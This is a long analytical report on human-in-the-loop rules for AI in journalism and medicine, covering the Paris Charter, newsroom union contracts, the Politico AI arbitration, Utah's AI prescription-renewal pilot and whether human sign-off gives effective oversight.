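Deezer's tags and the Authors Guild's stickers label work already on sale. Journalists have focused more on the earlier decision to publish, which they want a person to make. Newsrooms call this human agency, human oversight or keeping a "human in the loop", and they disagree about how much it requires.

### The Paris Charter

Reporters Sans Frontières, a press-freedom organisation, set up the commission that wrote the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism in 2023. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, chaired it. According to the European Federation of Journalists (2023), which had a representative on the commission, its 32 members came from 20 countries and specialised in journalism or AI. The Thomson Foundation and more than a dozen other organisations helped launch the Charter that November.

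Several of its ten principles concern a news outlet's own conduct. The outlet should let journalistic ethics govern its choice of technology, have AI systems independently evaluated before using them, be open about that use, and answer for everything it publishes. Other principles concern the public and the AI industry. For example, outlets should help people tell authentic material from synthetic, and should protect journalism's finances when dealing with AI companies.

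ICIJ (2023), a network of investigative reporters, reproduced a text with a principle on human agency, under which people should make both long-term strategic decisions and daily editorial choices. Editorial teams should define what each AI system is for, monitor its effects and be able to switch it off at any time. These powers apply to the system as a whole, so an editor who chose a summarising tool with care, wrote rules for it and could switch it off would seem to satisfy the principle without reading any of its summaries. The outlet would still be accountable for each summary, but it could meet that duty by correcting errors afterwards.

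The Charter is a declaration, and WAN-IFRA (2023), the main global association of news publishers, took part in the discussions but declined to endorse the final version because of its members' concerns. It reaffirmed its support for principles that publishers had written themselves. According to InPublishing, one objection was that publishers should set standards for technology. In Abbott's terms, this was a dispute over jurisdiction, since both sides accepted that newsrooms needed rules for AI but disagreed about who should write them.

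### What newsrooms allow without review

In August 2023, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies stories to other outlets, told staff not to use generative AI for publishable text or images (Bauder, 2023, *AP creates AI guidelines*). *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes a few trials that AP later allowed. In one, a model translated AP stories into Spanish, and a member of the Spanish-language staff edited the translations before AP sent them to customers.

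AP loosened its rules again in July 2026. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), its journalists may now use AI for tasks including early research, transcription, translation, headlines and story summaries. They may not use it in place of original reporting, fact-checking or editorial judgement. In three years AP has dropped most of its limits on what AI may write, but it still requires a journalist to review everything AI produces.

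USA TODAY Co., the newspaper chain formerly called Gannett, requires a "human in the loop" before computer-generated content appears online or in print. Its journalists' union says the company is breaking this rule by running DeeperDive, a chatbot that summarizes its newspapers' coverage, on their websites. At Politico, a political news company, the union contract requires human oversight, but managers argued that this requirement did not cover AI products built outside the newsroom. Both disputes are about AI text that appears next to articles under the same brand. Neither company argues that it may run an unread AI draft as an ordinary article.

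### From principles to contract clauses

Journalists' unions have bargained for duties that an arbitrator can check, such as giving notice before launching an AI tool or having an editor read a text before publication. An arbitrator would find it much harder to decide whether a newsroom had kept human agency central to its work. The NewsGuild represents 27,000 journalists in the United States. Its president, Jon Schleuss, told Axios that it has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, 2026).

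In December 2025 the union launched a campaign called News, Not Slop, which asks readers to sign a petition for safeguards. Its demands include that AI should assist journalists without creating original work and that "Journalists must have the final say in published work" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). The union does not object to a reporter using AI to search hundreds of thousands of emails for an investigation.

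Protecting jobs has been harder to negotiate than limiting what AI may do. The Seattle Times has agreed not to use AI to interview sources or write stories (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*). Staff picketed on 30 September because they also wanted a guarantee that AI would not replace anyone in the newsroom, including copy editors and photographers. Copy editors are the people most likely to check AI text, so a newspaper that replaced them could still require human review but have hardly anyone left to do it.

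Nearly 300 Reuters journalists in the United States authorised a strike in November after more than a year of bargaining. Their three demands on AI, according to Shah (2026) in *Reuters Sells Its Stories to AI Companies*, are human oversight of its output, larger severance payments for people it displaces, and a share of the money Reuters earns by licensing stories to AI developers. As of 24 November, they had not walked out.

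Journalists can protest without stopping work by withholding their bylines. From 28 October, staff at two Ohio newspapers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, withheld their names for 14 days from stories that featured the chatbot DeeperDive, a period that included the midterm elections. They have a right to do this on grounds of journalistic integrity, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026), and they wanted the company to pause the chatbot and follow its own policy. The union reports that in one instance in October, DeeperDive replaced a murder suspect's name with that of the reporter covering the case.

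The Ohio journalists wanted their names off text they had not written, but the complaint at the Tacoma News Tribune was that a writer had lost his byline on a story he had reported. A colleague found his feature, about a man who takes his golden retriever out in a motorcycle sidecar, republished in choppy prose without his name. Phillips, in *AI, meet CBA*, quotes a Northwest Labor Press account that traces the new version to the Content Scaling Agent, a tool that the paper's owner, McClatchy, uses to rewrite articles for different lengths, formats and audiences.

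### The Politico arbitration

The most important test of these clauses so far began in August 2024. Earlier that year the PEN Guild, the NewsGuild unit at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, had ratified its first contract, which required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially and substantively affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight.

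Politico published AI-generated "Live Summaries" during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that followed. In March 2025 it launched Report Builder, made with the company Capitol AI, which let subscribers to its professional service generate policy reports from Politico's archive. Politico gave its union, the PEN Guild, no notice of either product. In The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), the union alleged that one live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and that the company had quietly removed errors without following its correction procedure. Report Builder had produced text stating that Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, was still law, and had invented lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

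At the hearing on 11 July 2025, managers argued that the tools were experiments to which normal editorial standards did not apply, according to *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025), which summarises Nieman Lab's report on the transcript. They did not defend the quality of the output. MediaPost's *AI Fail* adds that managers described Report Builder as outside the newsroom. *AI in Court*, by Boston DSA, a socialist group that sided with the union, says managers argued in both grievances that the journalists' contract did not cover the tools because the company's technology and business staff had developed them.

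This defence has some merit, because a journalists' contract would not normally cover what a company's software team sells. But Report Builder's reports cited the journalists' bylined work and went out under Politico's name. If the defence had succeeded, any publisher could have avoided its AI clauses by assigning the tool to another department.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had given neither the required notice nor an opportunity to bargain over either product, and that both lacked human oversight, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The live summaries ran unedited at the top of the homepage, outside the normal publishing system, and stayed uncorrected despite factual errors and missing context. Report Builder issued 500-word reports, with headlines and citations, that no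 editor had reviewed. The arbitrator called some of its material "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. This summary of the award comes mostly from the winning side, but Politico's managers told staff that they respected the decision and would carry it out.

The arbitrator accepted that AI is the better choice if speed matters more than accuracy and accountability. If accuracy and accountability are the baseline, he wrote, AI "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The phrase "as used in these instances" leaves room for a tool whose output an editor reads. The clauses also gave the union no veto, and Politico could probably have launched both products if it had given notice, bargained in good faith and put an editor in charge of what they produced.

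The two sides then negotiated a remedy for months. In May 2026, 21 months after the first grievance, Politico agreed to close Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Report Builder had apparently stayed open for six months after the ruling. The union got more than the clauses required, but too late to protect anyone who had relied on the summaries during the election campaign.

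Politico has continued to invest in AI. *How Politico has boosted AI innovation by moving to one headless CMS* (Tobitt, 2026) describes its move to a single publishing system, which Politico hopes will make it more innovative. In November it began testing a service that gives some energy subscribers access to its reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. Politico's Report Builder tool wrote the summary itself, but with the new service the subscriber's own AI model writes it, so Politico has no draft for an editor to read. It is unclear whether the journalists' clauses apply to the new service.

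### A person who can stop the item

Neither of the products that Politico closed had a person who could stop or change an item before publication. Having such a person is a workable definition of human editorial control, and it is stricter than the Charter's notion of human agency. Being able to switch off the whole tool or correct an item later doesn't meet this definition, because readers will already have seen the item that prompted the action. A person with this control may still use it carelessly, which is a separate problem.

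Live summaries can meet this standard fairly easily. An editor can read a paragraph about a debate in a minute or so, and newspapers already edit live blogs at that speed. The review delays publication by a few minutes, and the publisher pays one editor for the evening.

Machine translation can also stay under human editorial control if the editor reads both languages. An editor who knows only the language of the translation will notice clumsy phrasing but may miss a dropped "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence. AP has Spanish-language staff, but a small publisher that wanted its stories in twenty languages would have to hire editors for most of them or publish translations that nobody there could check.

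Whether editors can review every version of a personalised story depends on how many versions there are. Suppose a newspaper publishes 40 stories a day and has AI rewrite each for five audiences. At five minutes each, an editor would need nearly 17 hours to read the 200 versions, or about two people's working day. If the AI wrote a different version for every reader, no staff could keep up. Editors can also approve poor versions. Personalisation may instead change only which stories a reader sees, so that an editor has approved every article but not the selection. The Charter treats this as a matter of diversity and asks outlets to let readers turn such systems off where possible.

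A chatbot that writes a new answer to each reader's question cannot meet the standard, because nobody can read the answer before the reader does. A publisher could limit the chatbot to passages from edited articles or to answers an editor had already approved, but this would make it more like a search engine. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* describes a conference where Dylan Freedman and James O'Toole, developers at The New York Times, demonstrated ways to prevent a tool from presenting an unsupported claim as a verified one. These constraints could prevent more errors than a hurried editor would, but an answer that misread a genuine source might still get through. They give people control over the kinds of answer that can appear, which is closer to what the Charter asks for than to what the Politico arbitrator found missing.

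### Errors in AI assistants' answers about the news

More and more people get their news from general AI assistants, whose answers newsrooms don't control. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested four assistants for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs. They judged the answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing and whether the assistant separated fact from opinion.

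Journalists in an EBU–BBC study found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers about the news. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. When minor problems are included, 81 per cent of all answers had at least one, according to The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

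Many of the answers counted in the 45 per cent figure may have been correct but credited to the wrong source, so the figure is not the share of answers that were false. Wrong credit matters a great deal to a broadcaster, but perhaps less to someone who wanted to know who had won an election. The judges also worked for organisations with a stake in the result. They did not mark human-written summaries for comparison, so the study does not show how often a hurried journalist would have made the same mistakes.

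The assistants were already improving. The BBC had published a smaller test in February 2025, and the share of answers to its questions with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in that test to 37 per cent in the international study. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones studied, so these figures are a poor guide to error rates in late 2026. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but no later international round seems to have appeared.

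### The publishers' reply

Publishers argue that strict rules slow them down and lose them readers. After Politico lost the arbitration, its chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that "we must adapt quickly". They cited new AI products that were changing how people find news, and described Google, Apple and Meta as direct competitors for readers' attention. Mathias Döpfner, who runs Politico's owner, Axel Springer, has told staff to use AI in all areas of their work.

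Some competing news sites have no journalists who could object to the use of AI. Tameez (2026), in *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught*, links to a Press Gazette report on AI-generated local news sites, one of which ran a story about a school in Enfield, Connecticut, as news from Enfield in north London. A union contract that limits AI cannot bind such sites, and publishers that have signed one have to compete with them.

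The publishers' case against requiring human review is strongest for chatbots, because a rule that someone must read every answer amounts to a ban. In 2025, 7 per cent of online news readers used AI assistants to get news, as did 15 per cent of those under 25, according to Reuters Institute figures cited in EBU (2025). A newspaper without a chatbot may lose these readers to ChatGPT. No editor reads ChatGPT's answers either, and they may draw on worse sources than the newspaper's own archive.

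The newspaper's name on an answer gives readers a reason to trust it, and the newspaper suffers the consequences if the answer is wrong. Sheikholeslami and Harris themselves called the newsroom Politico's greatest advantage. Schleuss argues that publishers who embrace AI are adopting something readers dislike, and that they should concentrate on people telling stories and holding the powerful to account. Neither side has offered figures on how many readers a publisher loses by reviewing AI text or by publishing it without review.

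The delay also varies by product. Having an editor review a live summary adds minutes, and 60 days' notice is a minor burden for covering a convention whose date is known a year ahead. The notice period is a heavier burden for a company trying to match a competitor's new product, though Politico gave no notice and took much longer than 60 days to settle the resulting dispute.

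## The physician's final decision in medicine

American states, like most countries, let only licensed professionals diagnose illness and prescribe drugs, so medicine, unlike journalism, did not have to invent a rule to keep a person in charge of AI's work. Medical associations have mainly tried to keep AI from weakening their members' legal right. They disagree about whether a doctor must look at every AI output, and they are still working out who should pay when a doctor accepts one that is wrong.

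### What the associations ask for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main organisation of American physicians, calls AI "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that it should support a doctor's judgement, not replace it. The AMA adopted its first AI policy in 2018, and its board approved a broader set of principles in November 2023. Its delegates expanded these a year later in *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*. They agreed that, with few exceptions, "there generally should be a human in the loop" who can override the AI's output in medical decisions. This person must be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, so a nurse practitioner or pharmacist would not count. The requirement protects patients from unqualified reviewers and also reserves this role for physicians.

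In 2025 the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national associations, replaced a 2019 statement with its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*. The new statement introduces the "physician-in-the-loop", a licensed physician who must "review and retain final authority over all AI outputs" before they affect a patient's care. This is stricter than requiring that a doctor be able to override a system, which a doctor can do without reading everything it produces. Yet the preamble accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently if people remain accountable, though the statement names no such tasks. An AI system that renews a prescription by itself affects care before any physician has reviewed its output, so the two passages conflict unless the WMA has some exception in mind.

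The AMA and the WMA both want physicians to keep the final decision without bearing all the liability. The AMA says developers of autonomous systems "must accept this liability" for system failures and misdiagnoses. It would also hold an employer liable if its mandate to use AI prevents doctors from reducing the risk, and would exempt physicians who had no reason to know of a problem with a tool. The WMA holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician, but that legal accountability should be "shared and proportional". Physicians can keep final responsibility while sharing liability if responsibility means the duty to decide and liability means the obligation to pay for harm. For example, a surgeon chooses an implant, but its manufacturer may have to pay if it breaks.

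By May 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 882 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. In 2019, European and North American radiology societies said in a joint ethics statement that radiologists remain ultimately responsible for patients' care and that patients should know when they are dealing mainly with an AI tool. In January 2024, societies from the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published a second statement, which also covers how to judge whether a tool is suitable for autonomous use. They thus leave open the possibility that a tool could work autonomously if testing supports it, whereas the WMA's definition seems to rule this out.

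The American Nurses Association, like the American Medical Association, holds that AI should support professional judgement and that the professional stays accountable. National Nurses United, a union, also wants nurses to be able to override AI without discipline, which physicians' associations mostly do not ask for. If a hospital's software warns of sepsis and its protocol calls for a blood test, a nurse who ignores the alarm because she thinks it is false may be disobeying her employer. The World Medical Association opposes making AI use a condition of licensure, participation or reimbursement, but it does not mention employment. It does object to using the data that AI systems collect about clinicians to penalise them. Physicians increasingly work for hospitals too, so they may also come to need protection from discipline for overriding AI.

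The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance asks practitioners to obtain patients' informed consent to the use of AI. The AMA prefers disclosure, because it thinks consent forms add paperwork and may delay care or put patients off. Psychologists have also urged federal regulators to act against chatbots that pose as therapists. Doctors reviewing AI output cannot solve that problem, because no professional is involved.

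### From policy to law

Physicians' best-known legislative success concerns insurers. The AMA's policy cites reporting by ProPublica that tools used by the insurer Cigna denied 300,000 claims in two months, with an average of 1.2 seconds of review for each. The AMA wants a physician in the treating doctor's specialty to examine any denial that an automated system recommends, and wants the treating doctor to have a chance to argue the case first.

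California enacted a similar rule in 2024 with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which the California Medical Association sponsored. Since January 2025, the act has prohibited AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issue, may make those decisions, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The act does not require the reviewer to be in the same specialty, and it lets AI approve claims without human review. The Department of Managed Health Care and the Department of Insurance enforce the act, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

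A 1.2-second review could hardly satisfy the act, but a regulator would have to examine an insurer's records to discover one. The act also has limited reach because federal law largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for older people. The AMA describes two class actions from 2023 that accuse UnitedHealthcare and Humana of using a faulty AI model to cut off care for elderly and disabled patients in these plans.

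Illinois went further for psychotherapy in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers had campaigned for. The act bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, notes and similar support, but they may not let it talk with clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

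In therapy, a ban makes more sense than giving the therapist the final say, because the conversation is the treatment. If a chatbot says something harmful to a suicidal client, the client has already received it by the time a therapist reviews the transcript. Newspapers face the same difficulty with chatbots that answer readers directly. The Illinois act exempts self-help material and religious counselling, and it seems not to cover a general chatbot that people confide in, if the company does not market it as therapy. States can also act without a new statute, as Pennsylvania's medical board did when it sued over chatbot characters.

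More laws may follow. According to the consultancy RSM (2026), the AMA counted 250 bills on AI in health care in 34 states in 2026, some of them on human review of clinical and coverage decisions.

### Why a physician should decide

When Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". His answer covers most of the usual argument for leaving the final decision to physicians, which is that a physician knows things about the patient that the AI does not and owes the patient a duty of care, and that an injured patient needs somebody to hold liable.

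A family doctor may know that a patient stops taking her tablets when she feels well, or that she understated her drinking on a form. This knowledge is a good reason to let that doctor decide. The case is much weaker for a radiologist who has never met the patient, or for a telehealth doctor reading answers that a chatbot collected. An AI system with access to the whole medical record might know more than either. Knowledge of the patient therefore supports a final say for physicians who have it, but most rules do not distinguish them from other physicians.

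A physician has a duty of care regardless of who is better informed. The physician must put the patient's interests first and can lose a licence for failing to do so, whereas a company's software serves whatever aims the company gave it. Insurers' denials show why patients need somebody with this duty. But a physician can ensure that the patient gets good care, as the duty requires, without making every decision personally. Doctors rely on automated blood counts without repeating them by hand. If a system were reliably better than the physician at some task, the same duty would be a reason to follow it.

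The liability argument for having a physician make the final decision rests more on current law than on anything about medicine. Courts know how to hear a malpractice claim against a doctor. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says they have not worked out liability for AI, mostly because nobody has asked them to. A legislature could make companies liable instead. The AMA wants developers to accept liability for autonomous systems, and if they did, patients would have somebody to sue even if no physician made the final decision.

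Together, the premises make a good case that a physician should be responsible for each patient's care and able to intervene, but they don't show that a physician must approve each output, which the WMA's definition requires.

### When the AI is more accurate

Critics object that if an AI system makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, giving doctors the final say will harm patients. Whether it does depends on how often doctors correct the AI's mistakes and how often they wrongly change its correct answers. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and doctors correct a share c of those errors and wrongly change a share f of the correct answers, their review reduces the number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f.

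If the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time and doctors catch half of its errors, they must change no more than about 1 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones to avoid doing net harm. If it is wrong only 0.2 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. So a doctor who still catches half of the errors can start to do more harm than good simply because the AI has improved. Trials of doctors working with AI measure these rates, which vary a good deal by task.

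One reply is that some errors are more serious than others. A doctor who delays ten harmless renewals to stop one dangerous drug combination has probably done more good than harm, but the formula counts every error alike. Another reply is that a system's average accuracy may not hold for a patient unlike those in its training data. The WMA warns that accuracy can also drift over time, and it wants physicians to stay able to do essential tasks when a system fails. Both replies are sound, but they support monitoring the system and sending unusual or risky cases to a doctor. They do little to justify having a doctor review routine cases when someone has measured the AI's performance and found that review makes it worse.

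The WMA also wants patients, where feasible, to be able to refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment. That seems right even if the AI is more accurate, since patients may turn down better treatment for their own reasons. But it gives the final choice to the patient rather than the physician, and a patient who preferred the AI's judgement could appeal to the same principle.

The threat of a lawsuit may also make a physician's final decision less independent than it looks. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a post on a medical blog, describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 72.9 per cent when an AI system had flagged the bleed. Telling participants that half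 of the system's flags were false alarms lowered this to 48.8 per cent. In a second study, about 75 per cent sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the flag.

These were mock cases, and real juries hear far more evidence. Still, a radiologist who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to accept an AI flag she doubts. Reading each scan twice would give her some protection but would take up time the AI might have saved.

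### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tested setting aside the physician's final say in prescription renewals. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive certain rules for a company that wants to try a new technology. In January 2026 the office announced an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose chatbot renews prescriptions.

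According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot asks patients about their medical history and looks up their existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then either sends a renewal to a pharmacy or transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor. It can renew 191 common drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control, for 30, 60 or 90 days. News From The States reports that the chatbot cannot start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. A renewal costs the patient $4.

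Doctronic's prescription-renewal system was supposed to become autonomous in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone unless its rules require it to call a clinician. Two hundred and fifty cases are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If reviewers found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases.

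The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, report any harm it learns of, and give the state monthly figures on renewals, refusals and physicians' agreement with the AI. Patients keep all their legal remedies, and the state can end the agreement at any time. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI.

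#### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after the agreement was in place. Its chair, Alan Smith, a family physician speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that officials had in effect told the board "you don't have a say in it". Five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the pilot.

In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state declined a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), partly on the ground that the system was not yet autonomous, since a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers who tried to mislead the system had found potential weaknesses.

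Public Citizen, a consumer group, supported the board in May. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, asked the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. These bodies had little power to stop the pilot because physicians' exclusive right to prescribe comes from the state, and Utah's legislature had authorised an office to waive it.

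The protests brought some changes. The office set up a joint working group with the board and began an independent evaluation. Slides that the State of Utah prepared for the board also list the removal of one drug from the pilot and clearer terms on liability.

#### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When that physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

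Only the cases in which the first reviewer hesitated went to a second, so this method could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. No second doctor checked the cases the first had accepted. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged the cases on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed anything it failed to ask about. The first reviewer's agreement rate, 91 per cent, is more informative. Utah's second pilot, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs, requires more than 98 per cent agreement in the first 250 cases before the company can move on, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

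The same figures also partly support critics of the physician's final say. Second reviewers approved roughly two thirds of the renewals that first reviewers had held up, which suggests that many of the delays were unnecessary. According to the slides for the board, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. If so, some of the disagreement with the AI reflects differences between doctors, and review by a single doctor is a less reliable safeguard than it sounds.

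The AI declined to renew 28 per cent of requests, and physicians considered 31 per cent of those refusals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said that the company could adjust the system to approve more. This would make it more useful, but it would then approve cases that the original had sent to a doctor, and the original's results would not show how well it handled them.

The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September, according to state data published by the radio station KUER in October. Doctronic has reported no adverse events, but a few hundred renewals are too few to show whether rare, serious harm occurs less often than when doctors renew prescriptions. Showing that would require a comparison group and follow-up of patients after they received their drugs.

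### AI that prescribes first

When AI renews a prescription, a physician has already made the original diagnosis. In October 2026 Utah went further and allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the pilot has three stages of physician review. It lasts a year and covers only mild to moderate cases, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that it was one of three pilots approved that month that could eventually operate without human review. The new pilots also cover physical therapy after childbirth, and outside evaluators will assess them, according to Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots,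 outside evaluators*. Two large hospital systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

Mello had warned of this kind of expansion when Utah approved Legion's pilot. She considered most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk but observed that people who agree to one use of AI soon end up with many more. Acne is a cautious choice for a first diagnosis because it is visible and rarely dangerous. But no physician has examined the patient beforehand, so the AI must also detect when the problem is something else.

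Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. U.S. Senator Bill Cassidy has circulated a draft bill under which Medicare would try out payments for AI systems that do clinical work autonomously.

Utah's AI office has drafted a bill, dated 24 November 2026, that would set permanent rules. The bill, intended for the legislature's 2027 session, would let AI act without a clinician's prior review only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. For all other clinical AI, a licensed provider would first have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" and decide. Checking a sample would not count as review, and neither would letting an output go ahead unless the clinician objects. The clinician would also need enough time and information to judge the output. Hospitals could not make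 using an AI tool a condition of employment, which would partly meet what the nurses' union wants.

The draft also divides liability much as the AMA has asked. A clinician who relied on a faulty output would be presumed to have acted properly unless a reasonable provider would have noticed the error. Whoever controls a system that acts before review would be liable for malpractice as a health care provider would be, and an agreement with the state could not waive that liability. Patients would then have someone to sue when no physician had made a decision. Hospitals may also become wary of autonomous AI, because the draft defines control so broadly that a hospital that only configured a system might have to pay the full damages.

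## Whether human sign-off amounts to oversight

Utah's draft bill would require a clinician to evaluate most clinical AI outputs before anyone acts on them, and the Politico arbitrator faulted tools whose output no editor had seen. Such rules call for human sign-off, meaning that a named person approves the AI's output. Sign-off is effective oversight, and reduces errors, only if that person can find the errors and reject the output. A signature is poor evidence of such oversight because it doesn't show how long the person spent reviewing the output.

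### Four conditions

A reviewer needs enough skill to judge the case without the machine, enough time to do so, access to the evidence or reasons behind the output, and the authority to refuse it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, derive a similar list from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. They think the reviewer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control their own actions and want to reduce the risk. That control includes staying attentive, which a normal person may be unable to do if the job is dull enough. They use "pseudo-options" for controls that make no real difference, such as a broken stop button or objections that the workplace ignores by default.

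European law sets out a similar list. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review, and the duties do not apply until late 2027.

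A sign-off can easily fail all four conditions. For example, a newly qualified doctor might have to approve 300 AI-drafted reports on the night's X-rays in the hour before the ward round. She would have 12 seconds for each report and would see the text but not the picture. She might also have rarely read an X-ray without AI, and know that her manager keeps a list of doctors who hold reports up. Every report would still carry a doctor's signature. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The doctor may also stop trying. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than participants who had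 one.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI system decides 100 cases and gets 4 wrong. A conscientious reviewer catches 2 of the 4 mistakes but also overrides 3 of the 96 correct answers, so the number of errors rises from 4 to 5. By this count, a reviewer who signed everything without reading it would have done better. In the table, the AI stays the same and the reviewer changes.

| Reviewer | Mistakes caught (of 4) | Correct answers overridden (of 96) | Errors left |
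|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Conscientious, as above | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Catches more mistakes | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Overrides fewer correct answers | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Better at both | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Catches every mistake but is too suspicious | 4 | 5 | 5 |

With an AI this accurate, a reviewer who overrides 4 correct answers cannot reduce the total number of errors, even if she catches every mistake the AI makes. Knowing when to leave an answer alone therefore matters as much as spotting errors. The reviewer does not need to be more accurate than the AI overall. A doctor who would get 10 of the 100 cases wrong on her own can still help if she overrides only the answers she is sure are wrong.

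### Physicians with AI advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions in dermatology. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing the answer and sources that an AI system called CORA had found. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their own errors but abandoned 23 right answers.

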